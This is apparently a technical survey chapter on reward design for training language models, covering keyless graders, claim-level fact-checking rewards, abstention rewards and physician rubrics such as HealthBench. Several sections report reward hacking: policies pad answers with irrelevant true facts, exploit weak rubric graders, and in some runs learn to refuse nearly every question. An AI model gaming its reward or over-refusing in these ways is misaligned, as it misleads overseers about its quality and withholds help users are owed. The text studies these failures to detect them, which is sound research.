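Model graders can also judge a response without a key, which would save the work of writing one, but the grader then has to work out the correct answer itself before comparing the response with it. When Yan and colleagues removed the keys from the ordinary set, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and that of most other models fell by 5 to 19 points.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models both to answer questions and to grade the answers without keys, and recorded how often each grader caught a wrong answer. The rate depended heavily on which model had written the answer. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger one. The researchers used problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so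 the drop doesn't simply reflect harder questions.

Weak models often contradict themselves or make obvious slips, which a grader can notice without solving the problem. A strong model's mistake tends to come early, for example when it overlooks a case, and the rest of the solution is consistent with it. The solution looks sound unless the grader notices that mistake. Human raters had similar trouble in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the trained policies' arguments had become more consistent but not more correct.

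A more capable grader helped only a little. GPT-4o graded weak models' answers better than a 7-billion-parameter model did, but the gap narrowed as the answering model grew stronger, because both graders missed more of the errors. Graders also rejected many correct answers to hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, and their own solution contained a mistake in 39% of these wrong rejections.

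Zhou and colleagues studied how to choose among finished answers, not how to train a policy. But a policy in training is meant to get stronger, so a grader without a key would probably catch fewer of its errors as the run goes on. With a key, the grader can reject a wrong result even if it can't find the flaw in the reasoning.

### Rewarding the probability of the key

Two methods from 2025, VeriFree and RLPR, keep the key but do without a grader. The policy writes its reasoning, and the training program then puts the key in place of the policy's own answer and calculates how probable the policy considers it. If the key has T tokens, and p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the policy gives them in turn, the basic rewards are:

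VeriFree: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

RLPR: (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T) ÷ T

RLPR bases its reward on the average probability that the policy assigns to the key's tokens after its reasoning. If a key has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.63 and the product is 0.081, so a single unexpected word would reduce a reward based on the product to nearly zero but has less effect on the average. RLPR also subtracts the average that the key would have received without the reasoning, so the policy gets little reward for a key it could have predicted without it.

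These methods need no second model, and they remove some of the randomness from training. If the policy, after its reasoning, has a 30% chance of writing the key, an ordinary checker returns 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy writes. VeriFree returns 0.3 every time. This is also the average reward that a checker using exact matching would give, so VeriFree likewise gives too little reward when correct answers can be written differently from the key. Suppose the key is "1/2" and the policy, after sound reasoning, writes "0.5" 70% of the time and "1/2" the rest of the time. All its answers are right, but the reward is still 0.3, and training will push the policy towards the key's notation.

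This does little harm when answers are short. When an answer is a sentence or longer, a good policy spreads its probability over many acceptable wordings, and the key is only one of them. RLPR's average reduces the penalty for different wording, but it can also give a high reward when the one improbable token is the word or number that matters. If the key is wrong, either method rewards the policy for becoming more confident in the mistake.

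## Facts in long answers: splitting text into claims and searching for evidence

A request for a biography has many good answers. One may focus on the person's childhood and another on their career, and both can be accurate with almost no sentences in common. A checker that compared an answer with one stored biography would reject every true statement that biography left out.

Giving a model grader a reference answer doesn't ensure that it will find factual errors. In one experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a grader checked news summaries for errors. It scored 0.565 when given only the summary, and 0.552 when also given a correct reference summary but not the news article. Guessing would score 0.5.

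A single verdict on a whole biography would also hide which parts are supported. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. Automatic fact-checkers therefore usually split an answer into claims and check each one.

### From an answer to a score

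First, a language model turns the answer into a list of atomic claims, statements that each contain one checkable fact. It should replace pronouns with names, because nobody can check "He moved there in 1993" on its own. A program then searches for evidence about each claim, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the web. Next, a language model reads each claim with its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it. Finally, a program combines the verdicts into a score. The simplest score is precision, the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims.

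A good grader can't make up for missing evidence. Kumar and colleagues describe a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it couldn't determine the cost from them. A grader that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the grader also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of prices per square foot. On a larger collection of labelled claims, three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, even though the most expensive grader cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Graders also need the right document, since a plausible but wrong one raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

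### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues first carried out the procedure largely by hand. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Freelancers corrected a machine-made list of claims for each biography, and other freelancers marked each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. This cost $4 per biography, or roughly 10 to 15 cents per claim. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. Precision was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which searches the web. It was lower for obscure people and for claims later in a biography.

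They then automated the procedure, and report that it estimates a system's overall precision with an error of less than 2%. This is accurate enough for comparing systems, but it is weaker evidence that individual verdicts are correct, because a false claim accepted in one biography and a true claim rejected in another cancel out in the average. If the verdicts are used in training, both mistakes change the policy.

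*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SAFE, which searches Google and adds two steps after extracting the claims. One rewrites claims with vague references, and the other discards claims that don't seem worth checking. These steps were slow and expensive at the time. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, estimate that running them on 100 claims, one after another, took 35 minutes with GPT-4, and that the fixed instructions alone cost about $1.70. For a biography with 35 claims, the instructions would cost about 60 cents before any searching or checking.

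Song and colleagues also found that FActScore and SAFE extract statements that nobody could usefully check, such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE split one sentence about the museum Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place", so a single fact could count several times. Their system, VeriScore, extracts only claims about events or states that a reliable source could confirm, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It uses the neighbouring sentences during extraction to fill in names, so it doesn't need a separate rewriting step. Three annotators preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. However, they were asked to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce.

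| System | Claims checked | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | All | Wikipedia | Precision |
| SAFE | All that pass a relevance check | Google Search | F1@K |
| VeriScore | Only verifiable ones | Google Search | F1@K |

F1@K corrects a weakness of precision, which is that a model can reach 100% by stating one safe fact. It combines precision (P) with an estimate of recall (R), which measures whether the answer contains enough facts:

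P = S ÷ T, R = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1, F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims that the tested models produced for that kind of question. With K = 20, an answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.53, and one with 16 out of 20 scores 0.80, although both have a precision of 0.8.

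### Turning the score into a reward

Researchers built these systems to compare finished models, but a group at Meta turned VeriScore into a training reward, partly because models trained to reason about mathematics and code had become less reliable on facts. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) measured an average precision across six sets of factual questions of 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning.

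The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, largely because it processed sentences and claims one at a time. The researchers sent all the sentences to the claim extractor in one batch, ran the searches in parallel, and then checked all the claims together. This took less than five seconds per answer with eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model running on 32 graphics processors. Their training used about 4,000 questions with four answers each. Checking those 16,000 answers one after another would take 22 days at the original speed and about 22 hours at the new one.

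An answer in the wrong format receives −1. Any other answer receives:

reward = S ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is close to precision. The added 1 prevents division by zero when an answer contains no claims. It also lowers the score of very short answers, so an answer with one claim, which is supported, scores only 0.5 on this term. The second term rewards detail, but the logarithm makes each further supported claim add less than the one before. In the third term, W is 1 if a model grader prefers the answer to the untrained model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. This term is meant to keep answers relevant and helpful. The constants λ and μ weight the last two terms.

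The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, with several choices of these weights. The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| λ (detail) | μ (relevance) | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
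| 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward with λ = 0.01 and μ = 0 gave the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. The policy had learned to add general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model's answer about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes consisted of a disclaimer that it had few details about him, followed by many correct facts about immigration law. The main model was trained with λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward has no separate term for detail.

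Even with those weights, a policy can raise its reward by padding its answers. An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 gets 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, from the first term. If the policy adds ten true but irrelevant claims, the count becomes 18 out of 20 and the term rises to 18 ÷ 21, or 0.86. This gain of 0.13 is larger than the 0.1 the answer can lose if the grader stops preferring it.

The researchers used different models for the reward and the final evaluation to reduce the risk that the policy had merely adapted to one checker. Human checking was expensive, so they relied on automatic verdicts alone for both the precision and the win rates.

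### One contradiction, no reward

Another way to prevent padding is to give no credit for additional claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) propose a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A model checks the whole answer for contradictions with the eight most relevant passages. The answer receives 0 if the model finds any and 1 otherwise. Because this method doesn't check each claim separately, it was two to four times as fast as VeriScore in their set-up. They also collected up to ten web pages for each question before training, so the checker didn't have to search the web during training.

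Under this reward, each additional claim adds risk but no benefit. If every claim had an independent 98% chance of passing, an answer with ten claims would receive the reward 82% of the time and one with thirty claims only 55% of the time. The safest strategy is therefore to say almost nothing. The researchers rely on the KL penalty to prevent this by keeping the policy close to the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the policy did produce very short, uninformative answers, but tripling the penalty stopped this.

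Training Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR reduced the share of unsupported claims in its long answers from 61.9% to 37.5%, and training with VeriScore as the reward reduced it to 40.6%. The two rewards differed more in their effect on general helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a model grader compares answers to everyday requests, the score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with Binary RAR and to 42.2 with VeriScore. However, the researchers tested VeriScore and a grader of general quality as separate rewards, whereas the Meta group's formula combines them. In biographies, training with Binary RAR removed mostly wrong or unsupported claims, as the total number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

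Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, found little difference between the two rewards. They trained several models with each reward and measured F1@K on five sets of questions. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 with the VeriScore reward and 65.8 with Binary RAR. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to about 68 with either. The measure may explain part of the disagreement, since F1@K gives less credit than precision does to a policy that improves by saying less. They were also comparing both rewards with their own method, so they had less reason to make those rewards perform as well as possible.

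In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) did all the searching before training. They had the original model answer each question eight times, extracted the claims and checked them against a copy of Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and minor points from the supported claims and used the rest as a checklist for that question. If a checklist has ten facts and a new answer states six correctly, contradicts one and omits three, it scores 0.6 for recall and 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86, for precision. A small model trained on the supported and refuted claims estimates how likely an answer's claims are to be true, without looking anything up.

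The checklist works much like an answer key with many entries, but it contains only facts that the original model produced. The small model has to use its own judgement on any other claim. Kumar and colleagues' results are a reason to be cautious about verdicts given without evidence, though their graders had no special training for the task.

### Five methods on the same test

Each of these projects used its own models, questions and measures, which makes their gains hard to compare. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to reproduce five methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* One was the Meta group's, which they call FactGRPO. The other four were:

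- FLAME (2024), which ranks answers by precision and trains the policy to prefer the better ones, using pairs collected in advance
- FactAlign (2024), which uses SAFE to label whole answers, and also labels individual sentences, as desirable or undesirable
- KnowRL (2026), which rewards short answers according to whether they are right, wrong or a refusal, and also checks facts in the reasoning
- FAITH (2026), which estimates from repeated answers whether the model knows something, puts this estimate in the prompt and adjusts the reward to match.

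They first rebuilt each method in a set-up close to the original. None reproduced in full.

| Method | Result compared | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Helpfulness win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Change in F1@100 after three rounds | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL | Accuracy on SimpleQA questions attempted | 1.9% → 4.6% | 2.0% → 5.7% |
| FactGRPO | Precision on biographies | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
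| FAITH | Average gain in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures are partial. FLAME made biographies 2.6 points more accurate than ordinary training did, compared with the published 5.6. FactAlign's released model was 2.7 points better than its starting point, and the failed retraining left out some of the original's general training data. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a ninth of the original training, so its result is weak evidence of what a full run would achieve. KnowRL's gain was reproduced but is misleading, since accuracy rose only because the calculation leaves out refusals. On 500 questions, the released model refused 93% of the time, compared with 10% for the model it started from, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

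The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of the five methods, using adapters, which are small sets of added parameters that are trained while the original ones stay fixed. They gave every version the same questions. The table shows results for TruthfulQA, a set of short questions, and for 490 biographies. Precision is calculated for each biography and then averaged, so it differs from the ratio of the two columns before it.

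| Method | TruthfulQA accuracy | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% |

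None of the methods gave a substantial gain over the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies were only about three words long on average. Its developers had first trained it on short answers to quiz-like questions, and this stage alone cut the average length from 274 words. FactGRPO's only statistically significant gain was 0.017 in F1@K for relevant claims, and it disappeared when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

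With every method, reinforcement learning or preference training added little to what the model had gained from the earlier stage of imitating examples. On long answers, it changed precision and F1@K by less than three points. The researchers suggest that the imitation stage had already set the length and format of the answers.

They trained each method once, on one fairly small model, with adapters and often with less training than the original developers used. Luo and colleagues gained more than six points on a Llama model of the same generation and size, which suggests that a longer or different training run could do better. The comparison therefore supports the claim that the published gains are fragile more strongly than the claim that such training can't work.

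### Irrelevant claims in the score

Amatya and colleagues use "filler" to mean claims that are supported but don't address the question. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact, a set of everyday factual requests. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one version of FactGRPO responded that it had no information and then described what garden designers do. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. Another answer received 0.84 for facts about the Shaolin Temple, although the question was about a humorist called Shaolin.

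The researchers describe this as reward hacking. Their examples show that the reward can be exploited, but not that training taught the policy to exploit it. FactGRPO's biographies contained filler 36% of the time, at the low end of the range for the methods that answered at length. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims from biographies, the untrained model lost more precision than FactGRPO. The Meta group's own experiments are better evidence, because when the group trained without the relevance term, precision and detail rose while GPT-4o's preference for the answers fell.

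Removing irrelevant claims introduces errors too. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic relevance check was correct for 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in precision are upper limits.

### Paying for "I don't know"

An ordinary answer key with no special rule for refusals rewards a policy for guessing rather than answering "I don't know". A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so even a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance scores higher on average than declining.

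In general, suppose a right answer earns a, a wrong one costs b, and declining earns c. Answering pays when

a × p − b × (1 − p) > c, or p > (b + c) ÷ (a + b)

KnowRL's correctness reward is +2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. If a policy has probability p of being right, answering earns 3p − 1 on average, which is more than declining earns only if p is above two-thirds. A policy that would be right half the time earns an average of 0.5 by answering and 1 by declining.

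| Reward | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple answer key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

Chen, Asai and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) for the point that the first stage of training rewards a model for predicting likely text, whether or not it is correct. Making that stage larger would therefore not be enough to stop a model from inventing facts, and later training has to give the model a reason to decline to answer.

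If the reward for declining is too large, the policy can learn to refuse nearly every question. In four of Amatya and colleagues' attempts to train KnowRL, it refused 97% to 100% of them. This can happen under GRPO because when seven answers in a group are wrong and one is "I don't know", the refusal gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the single accepted answer in the earlier example with eight answers.

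Training stayed stable only when the researchers first had the model imitate examples that mostly gave answers, and then used the lower learning rate from KnowRL's paper. Refusals remained at about 0.2%, but the average reward was −0.64, which is less than the model would have earned by refusing every question. The run was stable because the model rarely refused and training changed it slowly, so it did not learn that refusing earned more.

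The KL penalty helps to explain why Qwen3-8B didn't refuse everything, although Binary RAR rewards declining even more generously. In theory, the best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of every rewarded response to a question by the same factor. Right answers and refusals stay in their original proportions, while wrong answers become much rarer. Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 90% of the time, wrongly 9% and with "I don't know" 1%. Without the wrong answers, it would be right 99% of the time. For a harder question, which it originally answers correctly 1% of the time, wrongly 96% and with "I don't know" 3%, removing the wrong answers would make it decline 75% of the time. The model doesn't need to output a confidence estimate, because its original mixture of answers already contains this information.

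The results fit this pattern, although real training only approximates the ideal. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It also withheld some answers it would have got right, so the share of all questions answered correctly fell slightly. The model had learned when to decline without forgetting the facts, since its accuracy was 20.6% when the researchers told it to guess if necessary, compared with 20.2% before training.

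Refusing a whole request is a poor solution for long answers, where a model usually knows some of the facts. When Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with methods that teach a model to abstain, its average F1@K fell from 65.6 to 30.2. Their method instead labels each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable and trains the model to leave the unreliable parts out of its final answer. This raised the score to 69.1, and further training raised it to 70.6. VeriScore supplied both the labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from fitting the quirks of VeriScore.

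### Supported by a page and true

A page that supports a claim may be wrong, and some true claims have no page to support them. WebGPT's raters faced the same difficulty with citations. FActScore deals with it by measuring only whether a chosen source supports a claim, so the user has to decide whether to trust the source.

How a checker treats missing evidence can greatly change the number of claims it rejects. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted 2.8%. The remaining 42% were undecided, usually because the results didn't mention part of the claim. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, so a reward based on it penalises true facts that are hard to find. Binary RAR penalises only contradictions, so invented details can pass if no retrieved page mentions the subject. VeriScore's rule would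 reject 144 of these 320 claims, while Binary RAR's would reject nine.

Wikipedia pages can omit the evidence for a claim or contain errors. Min and colleagues found that an annotator had marked a claim that the writer Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul* as unsupported because Arbore's page didn't mention it, but the newspaper's page did. Another page contradicted itself about the film-maker Sajid Nadiadwala. Its table listed only one award, for a first-time director, while its text said he had won several and cited a news article that didn't support this. A checker that retrieved only the text would have accepted the error.

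Sources also go out of date. In one test of FactAlign, Amatya and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 2021, which could not support claims about events in 2022. Storing web pages before training, as Binary RAR does, creates the same problem for later events. If a fact has changed since the pages were stored, the checker may reject an up-to-date answer because it contradicts an old page.

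Changing the source of evidence can affect the score more than training does. Checking the same biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that answered at length. The untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web results had supported. The ranking also changed, with FactGRPO slightly below the untrained model on web evidence but significantly above it on Wikipedia.

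The other steps add noise too. Two runs of the claim extractor produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Replacing GPT-4o with another grader changed up to a third of the verdicts on the short questions in TruthfulQA.

To test VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims without seeing the automatic labels. Both decided that 24 of these were not really claims. They agreed with each other 78% of the time on whether the web evidence supported a claim. VeriScore's verdicts matched theirs 84% of the time on the 203 claims where the two researchers had reached the same verdict, but those were probably the easier ones. Its verdicts matched one researcher's 80% of the time and the other's 75% of the time, which is about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

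Where the two people agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. The sample contained equal numbers of different kinds of verdict, so these percentages don't apply directly to ordinary answers, but they suggest that VeriScore more often rejects a supported claim than accepts an unsupported one. In training, this pushes the policy to state facts that are easy to confirm online rather than true ones that few pages mention.

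## Rubrics written by professionals and applied by a model: HealthBench and its successors

A reply to the parent of a feverish baby can give bad advice even if a web search confirms every statement in it. Someone with medical training has to decide what a good reply contains, but no developer could pay doctors to read a million replies. So a doctor writes a rubric for each question once, and a model grader applies it to every answer the policy gives.

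A grader with a single answer key makes one comparison per answer, while a grader with a rubric gives a verdict on each criterion, and a program usually adds up the verdicts. The criteria can also cover things an answer key ignores. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise spurious steps in the working, which could catch an answer like the lucky 77.

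### Scoring one answer

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A doctor might write these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | True of the policy's answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to have a doctor see the baby at once | +10 | Yes |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | +6 | Yes |
| Names warning signs that call for an ambulance | +4 | No |
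| Suggests ibuprofen, which is unsuitable at this age | −5 | Yes |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that handles both signs:

reward = (positive weights earned + negative weights avoided, counted as positive) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

This answer gets (10 + 6) ÷ 25 = 0.64. Without the ibuprofen, it would get 0.84. An empty answer would get 0.20 because it avoids the ibuprofen.

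A simpler rule subtracts the penalty and divides by the 20 positive points, which gives 0.55, 0.80 and 0 for the same three answers. The choice makes no difference to the basic form of GRPO because, for any one question, the second score is the first one shifted and scaled, and the advantage formula removes both changes. The two rules lead to different advantages only if the developer also raises negative scores to zero.

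Two different mistakes could raise this answer's reward from 0.64 to 0.80. The grader might accept "keep an eye on him" as a list of warning signs, which is a wrong verdict on a sound criterion. Or the doctor might have left the ibuprofen out of the rubric, in which case even a perfect grader would give 16 ÷ 20. A better grader helps only with wrong verdicts, which Gupta and Joshi also distinguish from badly specified criteria.

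### HealthBench

The best-known collection of such rubrics is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 as a test of medical conversation. According to HLTH (2025), a health-technology outlet, OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who covered 26 specialties and 49 languages. The test has 5,000 simulated conversations and 48,562 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. TechRound reports that each criterion is worth up to ten points or carries a penalty. GPT-4.1 grades the responses. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* mentions two subsets, one of harder conversations and one, called "consensus", of criteria on which several physicians agreed.

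OpenAI checked the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. GPT-4.1 can therefore stand in for one more physician when grading ordinary answers. But physicians disagree, so a verdict that matches theirs can still be wrong. The comparison also did not involve a policy trained against that grader.

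OpenAI also reported that by April 2025 its models' answers scored higher on the rubrics than answers written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues calculate that 76.1% of HealthBench's weight goes to criteria that reward an answer for including something, so a physician who replies in three good sentences loses points for what they leave out. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that leading models' average scores had doubled within a year, but that their worst-case performance was about a third lower.

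A later version, *HealthBench Professional*, released in April 2026, covers questions clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work about patient care, documents and medical research. Its rubrics went through more checking, with at least three physicians writing and revising them over three phases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.4 beat physicians on the benchmark even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access. The company chose the examples partly because its own leading models did poorly on them, which should have lowered the models' scores.

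OpenAI now collects physicians' opinions continuously. By the company's own count in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses. OpenAI says their feedback becomes rubrics that researchers use to measure answers, but it doesn't say whether the rubrics also supply the reward in training.

### Rubrics as a training reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the data company Scale AI used rubrics for training. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. Having experts write the rubrics would have been too expensive at this scale, so language models wrote them, usually from a reference answer to each question. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, which the models labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

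Qwen2.5-7B, the model being trained, wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini graded them, and the GRPO algorithm used the grades to update the model. The researchers tried two ways of using a rubric. In the first, the grader judged each criterion separately and a program added up the weights. In the second, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The second did best. Compared with a grader that gave marks from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria for all questions, such as whether the answer was concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

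To find out who should write the rubrics, the researchers trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, which already had physicians' rubrics, and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Mark from 1 to 10 against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
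| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answer | 35.9% |

Removing the reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 points, leaving almost no advantage over simply marking answers against a reference. Gunjal and colleagues describe even the weakest rubric method as significantly better than marking against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points and they give no margin of error. The score also depended on which model wrote the rubrics. In a further comparison without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, against 32.4% for those of o3-mini, the smaller model whose rubrics had led to 35.9% with references.

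Physicians' rubrics did no better than rubrics a model based on a good reference answer, so experts might use their time better by writing the answer and letting a model turn it into criteria. But one experiment with a small policy is weak evidence for changing how a company spends its money. GPT-4o-mini also graded the policies both in training and in the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the gain there may come from features that this grader rewards. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem, and they also improved, though by less.

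### Wrong verdicts under a weak grader

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested how far GPT-4o-mini could be trusted in this role. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger and more expensive gpt-oss-120b as the grader. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which were not used in the training, then judged the same answers against the same rubrics.

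Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of the medical criteria, and gpt-oss-120b on 92.1%. Wrong acceptances made up 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 4.8% of gpt-oss-120b's.

Those figures describe answers from a policy that had not yet adapted to either grader. To track later changes, the researchers compared saved versions of the policy 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training grader had rejected for the earlier version and accepted for the later one, and calculated the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected. If an answer gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the share is 40%.

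| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the policy's apparent recent gains. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise. These estimates are cautious because all three panel members had to reject a criterion for it to count as rejected.

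The share could rise even if the policy found no new way to exploit the grader, because once real improvements run out, most new credits are mistakes. But other measurements also point to reward hacking. The weak grader's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training, when it reached 0.316.

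Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the grader gave credit when the answer met only some. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The weak grader gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions were almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of the kinds of answers that graders already misjudged. The small programming models in Zhang's experiment also kept making familiar mistakes, but here the mistakes became more common.

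Monitoring training with a panel of three expensive models is costly, so the researchers also tried a warning measure that needs no other grader. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write ten answers to each question, and measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In training with the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked. The training reward did not reveal that peak.

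### Wrong and missing criteria

The strong grader mostly eliminated wrong verdicts, so the medical run that used it is the best place to look for faults in the rubrics themselves. The three panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they compared answers without it.

Without the rubric, the panel rated the trained policy about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The policy's answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

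Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encouraged this because they mostly listed what an answer should contain and included little about what it should leave out. They sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to criteria that required the grader to check whether a statement was true or that ruled something out. During training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

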